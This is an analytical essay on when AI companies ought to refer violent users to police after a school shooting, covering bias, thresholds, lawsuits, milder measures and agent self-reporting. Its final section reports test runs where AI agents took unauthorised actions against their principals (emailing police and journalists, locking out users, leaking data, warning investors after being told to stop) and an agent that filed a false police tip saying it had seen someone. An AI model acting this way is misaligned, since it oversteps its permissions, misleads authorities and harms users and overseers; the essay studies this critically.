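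Concluding from a missed attack that the threshold was too high is hindsight bias. A reader who knows about the shooting may find it hard to imagine how Van Rootselaar's messages looked in June 2025 to reviewers who were also reading violent messages from people who would never hurt anyone.

*Outcome bias* is a separate mistake, in which people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the risk was. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man with heart disease whose doctor decided to operate. The operation would relieve his pain and extend his life by about five years, but 8 percent of patients died from it. In one version the man recovered, and in the other he died. Participants rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died, although the risk was the same in both versions. The bias appeared in all five of the paper's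 experiments, which also covered gambles for money. The participants who were asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count, but they still let it influence their ratings.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, came closest to testing the problem a jury would face. They asked one group whether a city should pay for winter staff at a drawbridge to guard against a flood. A second group learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and judged whether the city had been negligent. Both groups otherwise had the same facts, and the same rule required the precaution if the chance of a flood was above 10 percent. In the first group, 24 percent thought the precaution necessary, while 57 percent of the second group found the city negligent. A third group judged the city's negligence after a warning about hindsight, and 56 percent still found the city negligent.

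If OpenAI's critics are affected to the same degree, a decision that a quarter of people would have called wrong in June 2025 could now look wrong to more than half. These biases can also hurt companies that do report, because people who learn that the police searched a harmless man's flat may blame the company for a referral that was sensible at the time.

Outcomes can still be evidence, though. Outsiders don't know how dangerous accounts like Van Rootselaar's are, and the attack is some evidence of that danger. Baron and Hershey's participants already knew the risk was 8 percent, so they could learn nothing about the doctor's reasoning from the patient's death.

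### How many other accounts looked like hers?

A fair test of OpenAI's threshold requires knowing what share of users with similar conversations went on to attack and how often a report would have stopped those who did.

Suppose the chance that such a user attacks is either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, and nobody knows which. If OpenAI had closed 100 similar accounts and one user attacked, that result would be about four times as likely under the higher figure. If it had closed 1,000 and one user attacked, the result would be more than 800 times as likely under the lower figure, because the higher one should have produced about ten attacks. So whether one shooting is evidence for the higher or the lower risk depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI had closed.

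The harm of a false report also matters, so the table uses both ends of the earlier range. It again assumes that reporting an attacker saves two lives on average.

| Similar accounts for each attacker | Lives saved by reporting them all | Harm at 1/2,000 of a life per false report | Harm at 1/50 of a life per false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 2.5 | 100 |

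On either estimate, OpenAI should have reported all the similar accounts if there were 50 of them, and was right not to if there were 5,000. If there were 500, the answer depends on how much harm a police visit usually does.

Hardly any of these numbers exist. OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts it closed over similar conversations, and it couldn't know what became of all those users without help from the police. Its promised safety report will cover the period from July 2026 onward, so it won't include the decision about Van Rootselaar.

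Other attacks don't show how often users ask a chatbot the same things and then do nothing, because nobody has searched those users' conversations as carefully as the attackers'. The man accused of the Florida State University shooting had written to ChatGPT for a year, and the former student in Minnesota had asked it about heaven. Both cases show that a chatbot can receive many warning signs. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that a soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion.

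### The employees who wanted to call

The critics' strongest point is that some of OpenAI's staff wanted to call the police in June 2025. The shooting hadn't happened yet, so hindsight can't explain their view. OpenAI had also begun to loosen its referral criteria before the attack, so the company seems to have had doubts about them.

The employees' warning proves more if they rarely gave such warnings. If they had urged reports on 20 accounts and one user had attacked, their judgement was excellent and OpenAI should have followed it. Being right about one user would mean much less if they had urged reports on several thousand. Internal records could show roughly how many reports they urged, and would be better evidence than employees' memories now, which are also subject to hindsight bias.

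Managers who overrule reviewers because they think the evidence is too weak may be making an honest mistake. Doing so to avoid bad publicity, as the plaintiffs allege, would be wrong even if no attack followed.

### The duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, argues that OpenAI had a legal duty like the one psychotherapists have under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

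The court in *Tarasoff* held that a therapist who finds, or should have found, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The psychologist in that case contacted the police, but this didn't save Tarasoff, so a call to the police may not be enough to protect a victim.

Stacey argued in October that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answered that neither the company nor its chatbot is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) also reports that the company objects to being held to a therapist's standard. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a therapist meets a patient face to face and can ask questions, while an OpenAI reviewer sees a few flagged conversations. But a lonely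 person may tell a chatbot as much as they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI has chosen to let people use ChatGPT that way.

Even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn in this case. A later California statute limits liability to threats against a "reasonably identifiable victim", and OpenAI says the messages never mentioned the school.

Some evidence suggests that duties to warn can backfire. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates in American states that adopted such rules at different times and in different forms. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 percent. He attributed the increase to patients who stop confiding in therapists or avoid treatment, and to therapists who avoid dangerous patients.

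A 5 percent rise in homicides is a surprisingly large effect. If people who might see a therapist commit one homicide in ten, their rate would have to rise by half to produce it. States that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways that affected crime, and homicide statistics can't show whether a killer had given up therapy because of the duty. The finding applies only partly to chatbots. Therapy is meant to make patients less likely to hurt anyone, whereas the families claim that ChatGPT aided the attack. A would-be attacker who stopped using a chatbot for fear of being reported might lose a source of encouragement.

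### The lawsuits

The mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old girl who suffered a severe brain injury in the shooting, sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March 2026. Seven families sued in California in April. On 2 September, 30 students, teachers and other survivors also sued, and their American lawyer said they wanted a jury trial rather than a settlement, according to CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch 30 new lawsuits against tech company OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported that Eby blamed the company for walking away from mediation. The province filed its own suit later in September.

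By November OpenAI faced 41 suits in the California court. It first argued that a court in British Columbia should hear them. The families replied that almost everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that some of them could recover very little under the province's wrongful death rules. On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. It also argued that the claims of a defective product should fail because ChatGPT is an online service, not a product.

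On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material secret. According to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026), she allowed the parties to redact instructions for making weapons and one person's name, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints unredacted by 8 December. They must still settle which parts of the full logs to withhold. The order doesn't decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report anyone. Corley had scheduled a hearing for 17 December on moving the cases to Canada.

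The province's suit also depends on politics. After her party lost power, departing attorney general Niki Sharma asked incoming premier Lorne Doerkson to confirm that he would continue the suit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

In June, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe and failing to warn users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the Florida State shooting. A company can lose a case about what its chatbot told a user even if its reporting threshold was not too high, so a victory for Florida might offer little guidance on when to call the police.

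### Should the law require reports?

Neither Canadian nor American law required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, according to Van Dort. Both allow a company to disclose private messages in an emergency but do not require it to. She wants lawmakers to copy the American duty to report child abuse images, under which the largest providers can be fined up to $850,000 for failing to report. Under her proposal, experts would screen reports about violence before the police saw them. She adds that the European Union already requires large platforms to tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to life.

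The best argument for such a law is that a company has a conflict of interest when it decides whom to report. It pays for reviewing users and faces the anger of those it reports, while strangers suffer most of the harm from an attack. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told NPR that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them. A legal duty would also keep OpenAI from quietly raising its threshold again once the public has lost interest.

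Geist argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a duty to report would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and, if the standard were too low, would expose people to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that the duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies handle emails, text messages and stored documents too. He would instead make companies publish their standards and yearly totals of what they disclose. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

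Geist thinks people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. This guards against outcome bias, but a company can faithfully follow a bad process. A fairer test would be whether the process was reasonable given what the company could have known, including how its past decisions had turned out.

Like the rule on child abuse images, Van Dort's proposal wouldn't make companies search. That would give them a reason to look less, because they couldn't be fined for ignoring a threat they never saw. Companies that kept looking might report too much, as banks have.

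Van Dort concedes that a law might not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where it wasn't clear that a threat was credible and imminent. If the law had used OpenAI's old wording, reviewers could have made the same decision in June 2025 without breaking it. If lawmakers chose a lower standard, they would have to guess how many innocent people companies would report. Geist's yearly totals would help them estimate that number only if companies also published how many similar cases they didn't report and what happened in both groups of cases.

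Canada has so far proposed broader rules. Bill C-34, announced on 10 June 2026, would create a digital regulator and ban social media for children under 16. Chatbots would have to reduce the risk of users seeking harmful content and follow crisis steps when someone discusses suicide or self-harm. CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots* lists no duty to call the police among these measures, although the responsible minister, Marc Miller, blamed OpenAI's "egregious human error" when he presented them. Critics said the bill lacked detail. Officials expected that passing the bill could take a year and setting up the regulator another 18 months, so companies might not face its oversight until the end of 2028.

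## What can be done short of calling the police?

A provider worried about a user can act without reporting him. It can withhold an answer, ask what he is working on, give him a helpline number, close his account or tell his parents. It can also find out more before deciding, which is often the best response to a one-percent suspicion.

### What a second look is worth

The *value of information* is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if one learns something before making it. Suppose 1,000 users each have a 1 percent chance of planning an attack, and ten of them are plotters. A reviewer spends half an hour reading each user's older conversations. She finds enough to raise her estimate to 20 percent for 45 users, nine of whom are plotters. Her estimate for the other 955 falls to about 0.1 percent, though one of them is a plotter she has missed.

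As before, reporting a plotter saves two lives on average, and a false report does a fiftieth as much harm as a death.

| Policy | Plotters reported | Innocent people reported | Lives saved | Harm, in lives | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report all 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 20 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| Look first, then report the 45 | 9 | 36 | 18 | 0.72 | 17.28 |

Having a reviewer look into a case before reporting it spares 954 innocent people a report but misses one plotter. The gain is about 17 lives, or 0.017 of a life per user. Regulators value a life at $9 million, so half an hour of a reviewer's time brings a benefit of roughly $154,000 per user. The inquiry is easily worth its cost, even allowing for the loss of privacy.

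Information is useful, however, only if it could change the decision. If a false report did only 1/2,000 as much harm as a death, the reporting threshold would be about 0.025 percent. The provider should then report all 1,000 users whatever the reviewer found, because even those whose estimate had fallen to 0.1 percent would be above the threshold. Reviewing users first makes sense only if false reports do appreciable harm or the police can't handle all the reports.

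The inquiry also has to distinguish plotters from innocent users reliably. This reviewer flagged 90 percent of the plotters and less than 4 percent of the innocent users, a likelihood ratio of about 25. A user's own explanation is much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the user's claim that he was writing a novel lowered the estimate only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent.

If the attack is hours away, the provider has no time to investigate and must decide on the evidence it already has. When nobody knows the date, the expected harm from waiting depends on how strong the suspicion is. If there is a 1 percent chance that the suspect is a real plotter, an immediate report is barely worth making, so even a small chance of finishing in time can justify waiting for a perfect inquiry. At 20 percent, a perfect inquiry would avoid harm worth only 0.016 of a life, while an immediate report would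 save 0.4 of a life. Waiting would then be a mistake if a real plotter had more than a 4 percent chance of attacking before the inquiry ended.

### Ten measures, from mild to severe

The table ranks the measures by how much they intrude on the user. A provider may take them in a different order. OpenAI, for instance, has people review flagged accounts before it bans them.

| Measure | What the provider needs to know | Cost to an innocent user |
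|---|---|---|
| Withhold dangerous detail | Which information could help an attacker | A less useful answer |
| Ask about purpose | That the question is ambiguous | A moment's annoyance |
| De-escalate | That the user is angry or desperate | A patronising reply |
| Offer crisis support | What sort of help he needs, and where he lives | An irrelevant helpline number |
| End the chat | That he seems fixated on violence | An interrupted conversation |
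| Pause or ban the account | That he has broken the rules or keeps returning to violence | Lost work and access |
| Human review | That his messages deserve a closer look | A stranger reads them |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Whom to tell, and whether telling them is safe | Embarrassment, or trouble at home |
| Consult threat assessors | As much as possible about his life outside the chat | More strangers learn about him |
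| Refer him to the police | That the danger outweighs the harm of a false report | Anything from a records check to an arrest |

### Changing the conversation

A chatbot can withhold dangerous detail without judging the user. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also plans to have ChatGPT respond to warning signs of possible violence in a user's recent chats by being more cautious with information that someone could misuse.

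A plotter may still find the detail elsewhere, or split his request into innocent-looking pieces. *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots from Aiding Violent Attacks* (Kaun, 2026) describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which eight of ten popular chatbots would help a teenager plan an attack. Most of them, though not Claude, consistently failed to connect his separate prompts. Companies have since announced new safeguards, but on 3 December a coalition of American prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others to do more to stop people planning gun violence with chatbots (AsiaOne, *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026).

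A chatbot can ask "What are you working on?", which an innocent user can answer in a few seconds. The question may also warn a plotter to watch what he types, which would leave reviewers with less evidence. OpenAI's public account of its safeguards doesn't list asking this question. The user's answer is more informative if the chatbot acts on it. If the concert-hall user says he is writing an evacuation plan, the chatbot can offer to draft one. A safety officer will probably accept, while a plotter may keep asking about the locks.

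De-escalation means answering anger or despair in a way that calms the user. OpenAI describes this as a goal when users are in distress or might harm themselves. But a chatbot that tries to be sympathetic can end up agreeing with a dangerous person. In a lawsuit, a San Francisco woman alleges that ChatGPT told her increasingly paranoid former boyfriend that his sanity was at "level ten", according to IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. ChatGPT also cooperated for hours with the Texas teenager who role-played a school shooting, when he may have needed someone to change the subject.

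OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand startup, for crisis support. When an AI detects signs of a crisis, ThroughLine matches the user with one of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. According to The Standard's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, the service covered self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders in April 2026, but not violent extremism. ThroughLine was testing a tool that would combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental-health services, and had set no release date. If a helpline isn't prepared for a caller who wants to hurt other people, he could feel rejected by yet another service.

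Canada's Bill C-34 would make crisis support compulsory in some cases. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt immediately and direct him to a service where a person was available at that moment. The concert-hall user has expressed no such intention, so the duty wouldn't apply to him. A chatbot might mistakenly apply it to a novelist who writes his killer's lines in the first person.

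### Ending chats and closing accounts

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin reported that the company might pause the account if that happened several times. OpenAI hasn't said how many chats ChatGPT has ended or how many accounts it has paused.

Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from encouraging a fantasy or supplying the next step of a plan. It can also cut off someone who has just admitted something he would be too embarrassed to tell a person. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that if a chatbot shuts down such a conversation, "no one knows that happened" and the user may still have no support. A provider can partly avoid this by offering a helpline before the chat closes and having a reviewer read the conversation afterwards.

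A ban may stop a provider from observing a user without removing the danger. The Standard cites a 2025 New York University study that found heavier moderation had driven sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram. The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI closed her first. Bélisle-Pipon argues in *Danger was flagged, but not reported* that the closure resolved OpenAI's liability but left a person with violent thoughts cut off from any intervention.

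Leaving an account open is risky too, because the provider may go on helping a plotter. The provider could instead restrict the account, so that the user could still talk about his feelings but not get information about weapons or security. It could also have someone read his messages for a while. An innocent user would keep his account but lose some privacy. This approach makes most sense when the user seems to confide only in the chatbot. If the chatbot is mainly giving him technical help or encouragement, a ban does more good.

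### Telling someone else

Human reviewers can correct the software when it flags too much or too little. According to the San Francisco woman's lawsuit, OpenAI's software flagged her former boyfriend's account over "mass casualty weapons" and the company suspended it, but restored it after a human review. By January 2026 he was under arrest, accused of making bomb threats and of assault with a deadly weapon. If the allegation is true, the reviewer lifted a justified suspension. OpenAI and Anthropic both use human reviewers, and they could have a second reviewer check decisions to clear the most alarming accounts.

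A parent can often find out things that no reviewer can, such as whether the gun in a photograph is real. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for when it pauses one. When a teenager shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI tells parents only what they need to know to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the chats.

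These alerts reach only families that have linked their accounts. A violent parent might punish a child for a joke, and a careless one might ignore the alert and leave a rifle in the cupboard. A parent could also be in danger from the child, as in Tumbler Ridge, where the attacker killed her mother before going to the school.

In April OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult name someone for it to notify when he might need support. The feature suits a lonely user who knows he sometimes gets desperate. A plotter is unlikely to name anyone who would stop him, and he might name an accomplice.

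Threat assessors can check whether worrying talk comes with other warning behaviours, and OpenAI consults specialists in mental health and behaviour on difficult cases. But the law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, notes that assessors normally also consider a person's psychiatric and criminal history and access to weapons, while AI companies mostly have "fragments of language". An expert who sees only the chat may recognise that the risk is uncertain but struggle to determine how serious it is.

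A referral to the police is the last measure, and OpenAI reserves it for risks it considers imminent and credible. The earlier measures can make a referral more useful. For example, a detective can do more with a user's questions if the referral also includes the fact that the user refused three offers of help and gave two different reasons for asking.

### Evidence from schools, Chicago and a mental-health app

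The best-studied threat-assessment teams work in schools. The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed guidelines to help school staff find out whether a pupil who made a threat meant it, and deal with the quarrel or other problem behind it. *Holding collaboration together* cites a review in which 18 of 23 articles on school threat assessment concerned some version of these guidelines.

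There is good evidence that teams can replace punishment with help. In a trial published in 2012, Cornell and two colleagues randomly assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to continue as before, and compared what happened to 201 pupils who made threats. In the schools that used the guidelines, the odds that a pupil got counselling were about four times as high, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high.

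Massacres are too rare for a trial of that size to show whether the teams prevent them. If one threatening pupil in 1,000 went on to attack and the teams halved that rate, researchers would need about 94,000 such pupils for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

German researchers studied a similar programme, NETWASS, in 98 schools with 3,473 staff, some of whom got more training than others. According to *Protecting Educators*, the programme affected how safe crisis team members felt, but not how safe other staff felt. Staff's feelings of safety are weak evidence of whether pupils were any safer.

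An American school psychologist quoted in *School Safety Concerns and Solutions* described a school that had no team, sent every case straight to the police, and suspended or expelled the pupil. "This is not effective," the psychologist wrote. An AI company that only bans and reports people is in much the same position. But a school team can talk to the pupil, his teachers and his parents, so a company's reviewers may not get the same results.

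Some stronger evidence supports programmes for people drawn to violence, though most of it concerns ordinary violence. Heller and colleagues (2017) tested Becoming a Man, which teaches teenage boys in Chicago to slow down and think before they react. In two randomised trials with about 4,800 boys, participants had 45 to 50 percent fewer arrests for violent crime while the programme ran, but there was no clear effect on violent crime after it ended. Learning to slow down might not stop someone from carrying out a massacre, because massacres, unlike most street fights, are usually planned rather than impulsive. Britain's Prevent programme works with people closer to those who might plan a massacre, but its results have no comparison group.

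Software can persuade at least some people to seek help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) ran a randomised trial on Koko, a mental-health app that used software to identify posts by people in crisis and offered them crisis services. Some users also got brief automated messages meant to overcome their reasons for not using those services. Only 41 percent of users answered a follow-up a few hours later, but among them the messages were associated with a 23 percent increase in self-reported use of crisis services. These users were in distress and had chosen a mental-health app, whereas someone planning an attack may not want help. No comparable trial seems to exist for chatbots that try to turn people away from violence.

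### A body between the companies and the police

Some Canadian writers want an independent body to receive AI companies' reports before the police do. Bélisle-Pipon supports a version of this idea. Diab discusses it under the name "AI services coordinators" in a piece published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, but credits it to other commentators and doubts that it would work.

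A company could send its most worrying cases to an outside body, where trained threat assessors would decide whether to close each one, seek help for the user or tell the police. Canadian banks already report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence agency, which decides what to pass on to the police.

If AI companies could report to a shared body of assessors, those afraid of lawsuits could report a case without sending officers to anyone's door. The assessors would judge OpenAI's and Anthropic's users by the same standard, and might notice when both companies had reported the same person. If the police told the body how each case ended, it could also measure how often reports were right, which no company can do alone.

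The body would still need the companies to do most of the sorting. If each case took four hours, about five full-time assessors could handle the 2,140 reports a year in the example with 1.2 billion users. If the provider passed on all 1.2 million flags without reviewing them, the body would need about 2,600 assessors.

Diab objects that the assessors would have only the same fragments of conversation as the companies. Access to police and health records would help, but it would give a new agency a great deal of power over people who had only talked to a chatbot. He also objects that the system would depend on companies continuously scanning millions of private conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic already scan for threats, but a law that relied on the scanning would make it harder to stop.

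The body could also increase the number of people whose messages leave the company. Suppose that sending an innocent user's case to assessors did a tenth as much harm as reporting him to the police, and that these referrals still stopped as many real plots. The reporting threshold would then fall from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and companies could justify sending much weaker cases. Each innocent person would suffer less, but many more people would have a file. The law should therefore limit what the body may keep and for how long, and require it to delete cases it closes.

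The Digital Safety Commission that Bill C-34 would create has almost the same name as the triage body Bélisle-Pipon proposed, but the tasks listed in the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* don't include assessing dangerous users. The only triage the document mentions is of complaints about content that social media services should remove.

The commission could issue guidance on when companies should contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Chatbot companies would also have to be open about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026). The Government of British Columbia wants a single national threshold instead, and has questioned "what teeth" the commission will have.

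Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with input from police and mental-health experts. Voluntary standards avoid a legal incentive to over-report, but a company could abandon them when they became inconvenient. Parliament could still add a triage role to the bill. A House of Commons committee was studying the bill on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026).

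## Should the AI itself be able to contact the authorities?

An AI agent with email access could report the concert-hall user itself, but Anthropic and OpenAI both tell their models not to report people on their own initiative. That rule is easy to defend when the evidence is three questions about a building, but harder if nobody at the company is reading the conversation when a user writes that he is outside the hall with a rifle.

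### What agents have done in tests

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, a document describing how the model behaved in testing. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes the passage that caused an outcry. When testers gave the model a command line, showed it serious wrongdoing by its users and told it something like "take initiative", it frequently took "very bold action". This included locking users out of systems and sending bulk emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman said the behavior couldn't happen in normal use, because the tests combined unusually free access to tools with very unusual instructions. Anthropic also warned that the model could make mistakes if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

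The developer Theo Browne then built SnitchBench to test whether other companies' models would do the same. He gave them four internal documents from a fictional drug company that was faking trial results. Each was more incriminating than the last, from data tampering to patients' deaths, according to dev.ua's *Whistleblower Champion*. *Recreating Theo's SnitchBench with LLM* (Willison, 2025) reports that in a version with email and an instruction to act boldly, the government received a message 77.8 percent of the time. In July 2025 Browne said that xAI's Grok 4 would always report suspected wrongdoing, according to Neowin's *Grok 4 will always snitch on you and email the feds*.

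Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), named after software that uses one AI to test another, placed models in fictional organisations as autonomous agents. Each agent had a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and evidence of wrongdoing was hidden deep in its files. Agents with a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, such as protecting patients, were much more likely to report it than agents acting as someone's assistant, which usually just told their user. Agents contacted outside authorities only when senior managers were clearly involved, and otherwise tended to raise the matter internally.

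Some models tried to report conduct that the documents explicitly described as harmless. In one scenario, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean, but its staff wrote about keeping this "under wraps". Models sometimes reported this, though less often than real wrongdoing. Anthropic concluded that models respond partly to how a story is told. Adding a line like "The FDA cannot find out about this" measurably increased reporting by two older Claude models, but not by the others. This is a concern for people who write thrillers with a chatbot, because thrillers often contain such lines.

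*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these tests. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company finds that its employer has apparently exaggerated a safety result. Across 13 models with 20 runs each, agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so three times and six other models once each, while Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 never did. Zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. The researchers also refined the scenario on particular models, so the counts can't be used to rank them. The counts also don't show that models have become less likely to disclose information since SnitchBench, which used different instructions.

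GPT-5.5 acted differently across nearly identical runs of another scenario, in which it worked on the laptop of a company founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. In some runs it helped him, and in one it refused to send a misleading notice. In another, it told a lawyer what it had found and later warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop taking actions.

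*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a set of test scenarios by Agrawal and colleagues. Its definition of whistleblowing includes unapproved messages to a company's own compliance team, so a high score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model had contacted the police.

Most of these scenarios involve corporate wrongdoing and include documents that set out what happened, so they show only indirectly whether an agent would report a suspected massacre on thin evidence. An informal demonstration in Geeky Gadgets' *AI Snitch?* is slightly more relevant. The experimenters connected Claude 4 to a telephone service, and it reported a prompt about bypassing a password. The request could have been innocent, since people often forget their own passwords, but one demonstration can't show how often a model would make this mistake.

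### The companies' rules

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave. The version of 21 January 2026 accepts that Claude could in principle be right to report severe misconduct to outsiders without permission, once it had exhausted other options, but asks Claude to treat this as basically ruled out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, mistakes could be very harmful, and society has no arrangements for such reports. It concedes that Claude may therefore do less than an exemplary professional would. Claude can still object, decline to help, or use a reporting channel that someone with the authority has given it.

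OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, forbids them to pursue additional goals of their own. As Lynch and colleagues quote it, these goals include "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", with whistleblowing and vigilantism as examples. GPT-5.5 therefore broke the rule when it warned the investors. It should have refused to help the founder and taken no further action.

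Anthropic's reasons could no longer apply if Claude's judgement improved and the police set up a way to receive its reports, and Anthropic would then have to reconsider. OpenAI's rule is about the model's role, so greater accuracy alone wouldn't be a reason to change it.

"Whistleblowing" may also be the wrong word for a report about a user. Slavkovik and colleagues reserve it for reports about the organisation that makes or runs the agent. They treat a report about a user as an exception to confidentiality, like a doctor's decision to disclose what a patient said. Arguments for protecting whistleblowers don't automatically justify reporting users, because an employee who exposes her employer is usually the weaker party, while an AI company that exposes a customer is not.

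### The case for letting it call

An AI agent could call the police in seconds. The attack at Florida State University began about three minutes after the accused student's last question to ChatGPT, too soon for an employee to read the conversation and find the right police force. But the AI would have had to infer from the questions that an attack was coming, because the reported messages from that morning didn't announce one.

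A provider could get much of that speed by having reviewers on duty at night. In the example with 1.2 billion users, the detector flagged about 3,300 people a day. If the AI marked one flag in a hundred as urgent and each took ten minutes to read, the urgent ones would take five and a half hours a day. A single reviewer on duty around the clock would be busy less than a quarter of the time, so the lack of a reviewer is mostly a reason to hire some rather than to let the AI contact the authorities itself.

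When a model runs on the user's own computer and no company sees the conversation, reviewers can't help, and a call from the model to the authorities might be the only warning. But someone who controls the model can also disconnect it from email and the telephone, and a careful plotter would do so.

Supporters can also appeal to what a person would do. A secretary who found a plan for a massacre in her employer's files would call the police, and most people would blame her if she didn't. But she would probably know him, and she could describe his behaviour to a detective. She would also probably face such a choice only once in her life, whereas a widely used model would face it in thousands of conversations.

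Finally, a massacre is irreversible, but so is a police shooting like the one that killed Andrew Finch in Wichita, and a warning of an imminent attack is the kind most likely to bring armed officers.

### The case against

Copies of one model can repeat the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a television series about a siege at a concert hall prompts 50,000 viewers to ask a chatbot how such an attack would work. Human reviewers would make different mistakes about these conversations, and one reviewer would soon mention the series to the others. GPT-5.5's runs show that copies of a model don't always act alike, but a model that wrongly called the police in one in ten of these conversations would still make 5,000 false reports. OpenAI would take about six years to make that many referrals at its recent pace. The company could correct every copy at once, but only after noticing the problem.

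Late on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police the false homicide tip mentioned earlier, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* calls it the first known case of its kind. According to Anderson's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the model had been generating example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and performing them. Anthropic had forbidden it to create accounts, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but hadn't told it to avoid forms, The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports. On the police form, the model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", though it had seen nobody.

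It isn't clear who should be held responsible for such a mistake. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give the police a false report, but The Times of Israel points out that the law refers to "a person". The model isn't a person, and Anthropic says it didn't discover the tip until 28 September. Slavkovik and colleagues want lawmakers to decide who is liable when a machine wrongly discloses information. This objection is the easiest to meet, because a law could hold a company responsible for its agent's reports as if an employee had made them.

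The police also have no established way to receive a report from an AI. In Philadelphia, the website's email system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never saw it. The department said any tip is "a lead to assess", whoever sends it, according to Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, but a true warning could also have gone to spam. An AI with a real warning might do no better by telephone, because it could fail the questions that dispatchers are designing to detect swatters' artificial voices.

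An agent also has limited means of checking its suspicion. It can ask the user what he is doing or search the files it already has, but it can't visit him, and calling his sister would reveal his messages to her. Giving it more access would help, but it would then be searching a man's private papers without a warrant on a one-percent suspicion. Anthropic notes that current systems often have limited or skewed information about their situation and misunderstand what they have.

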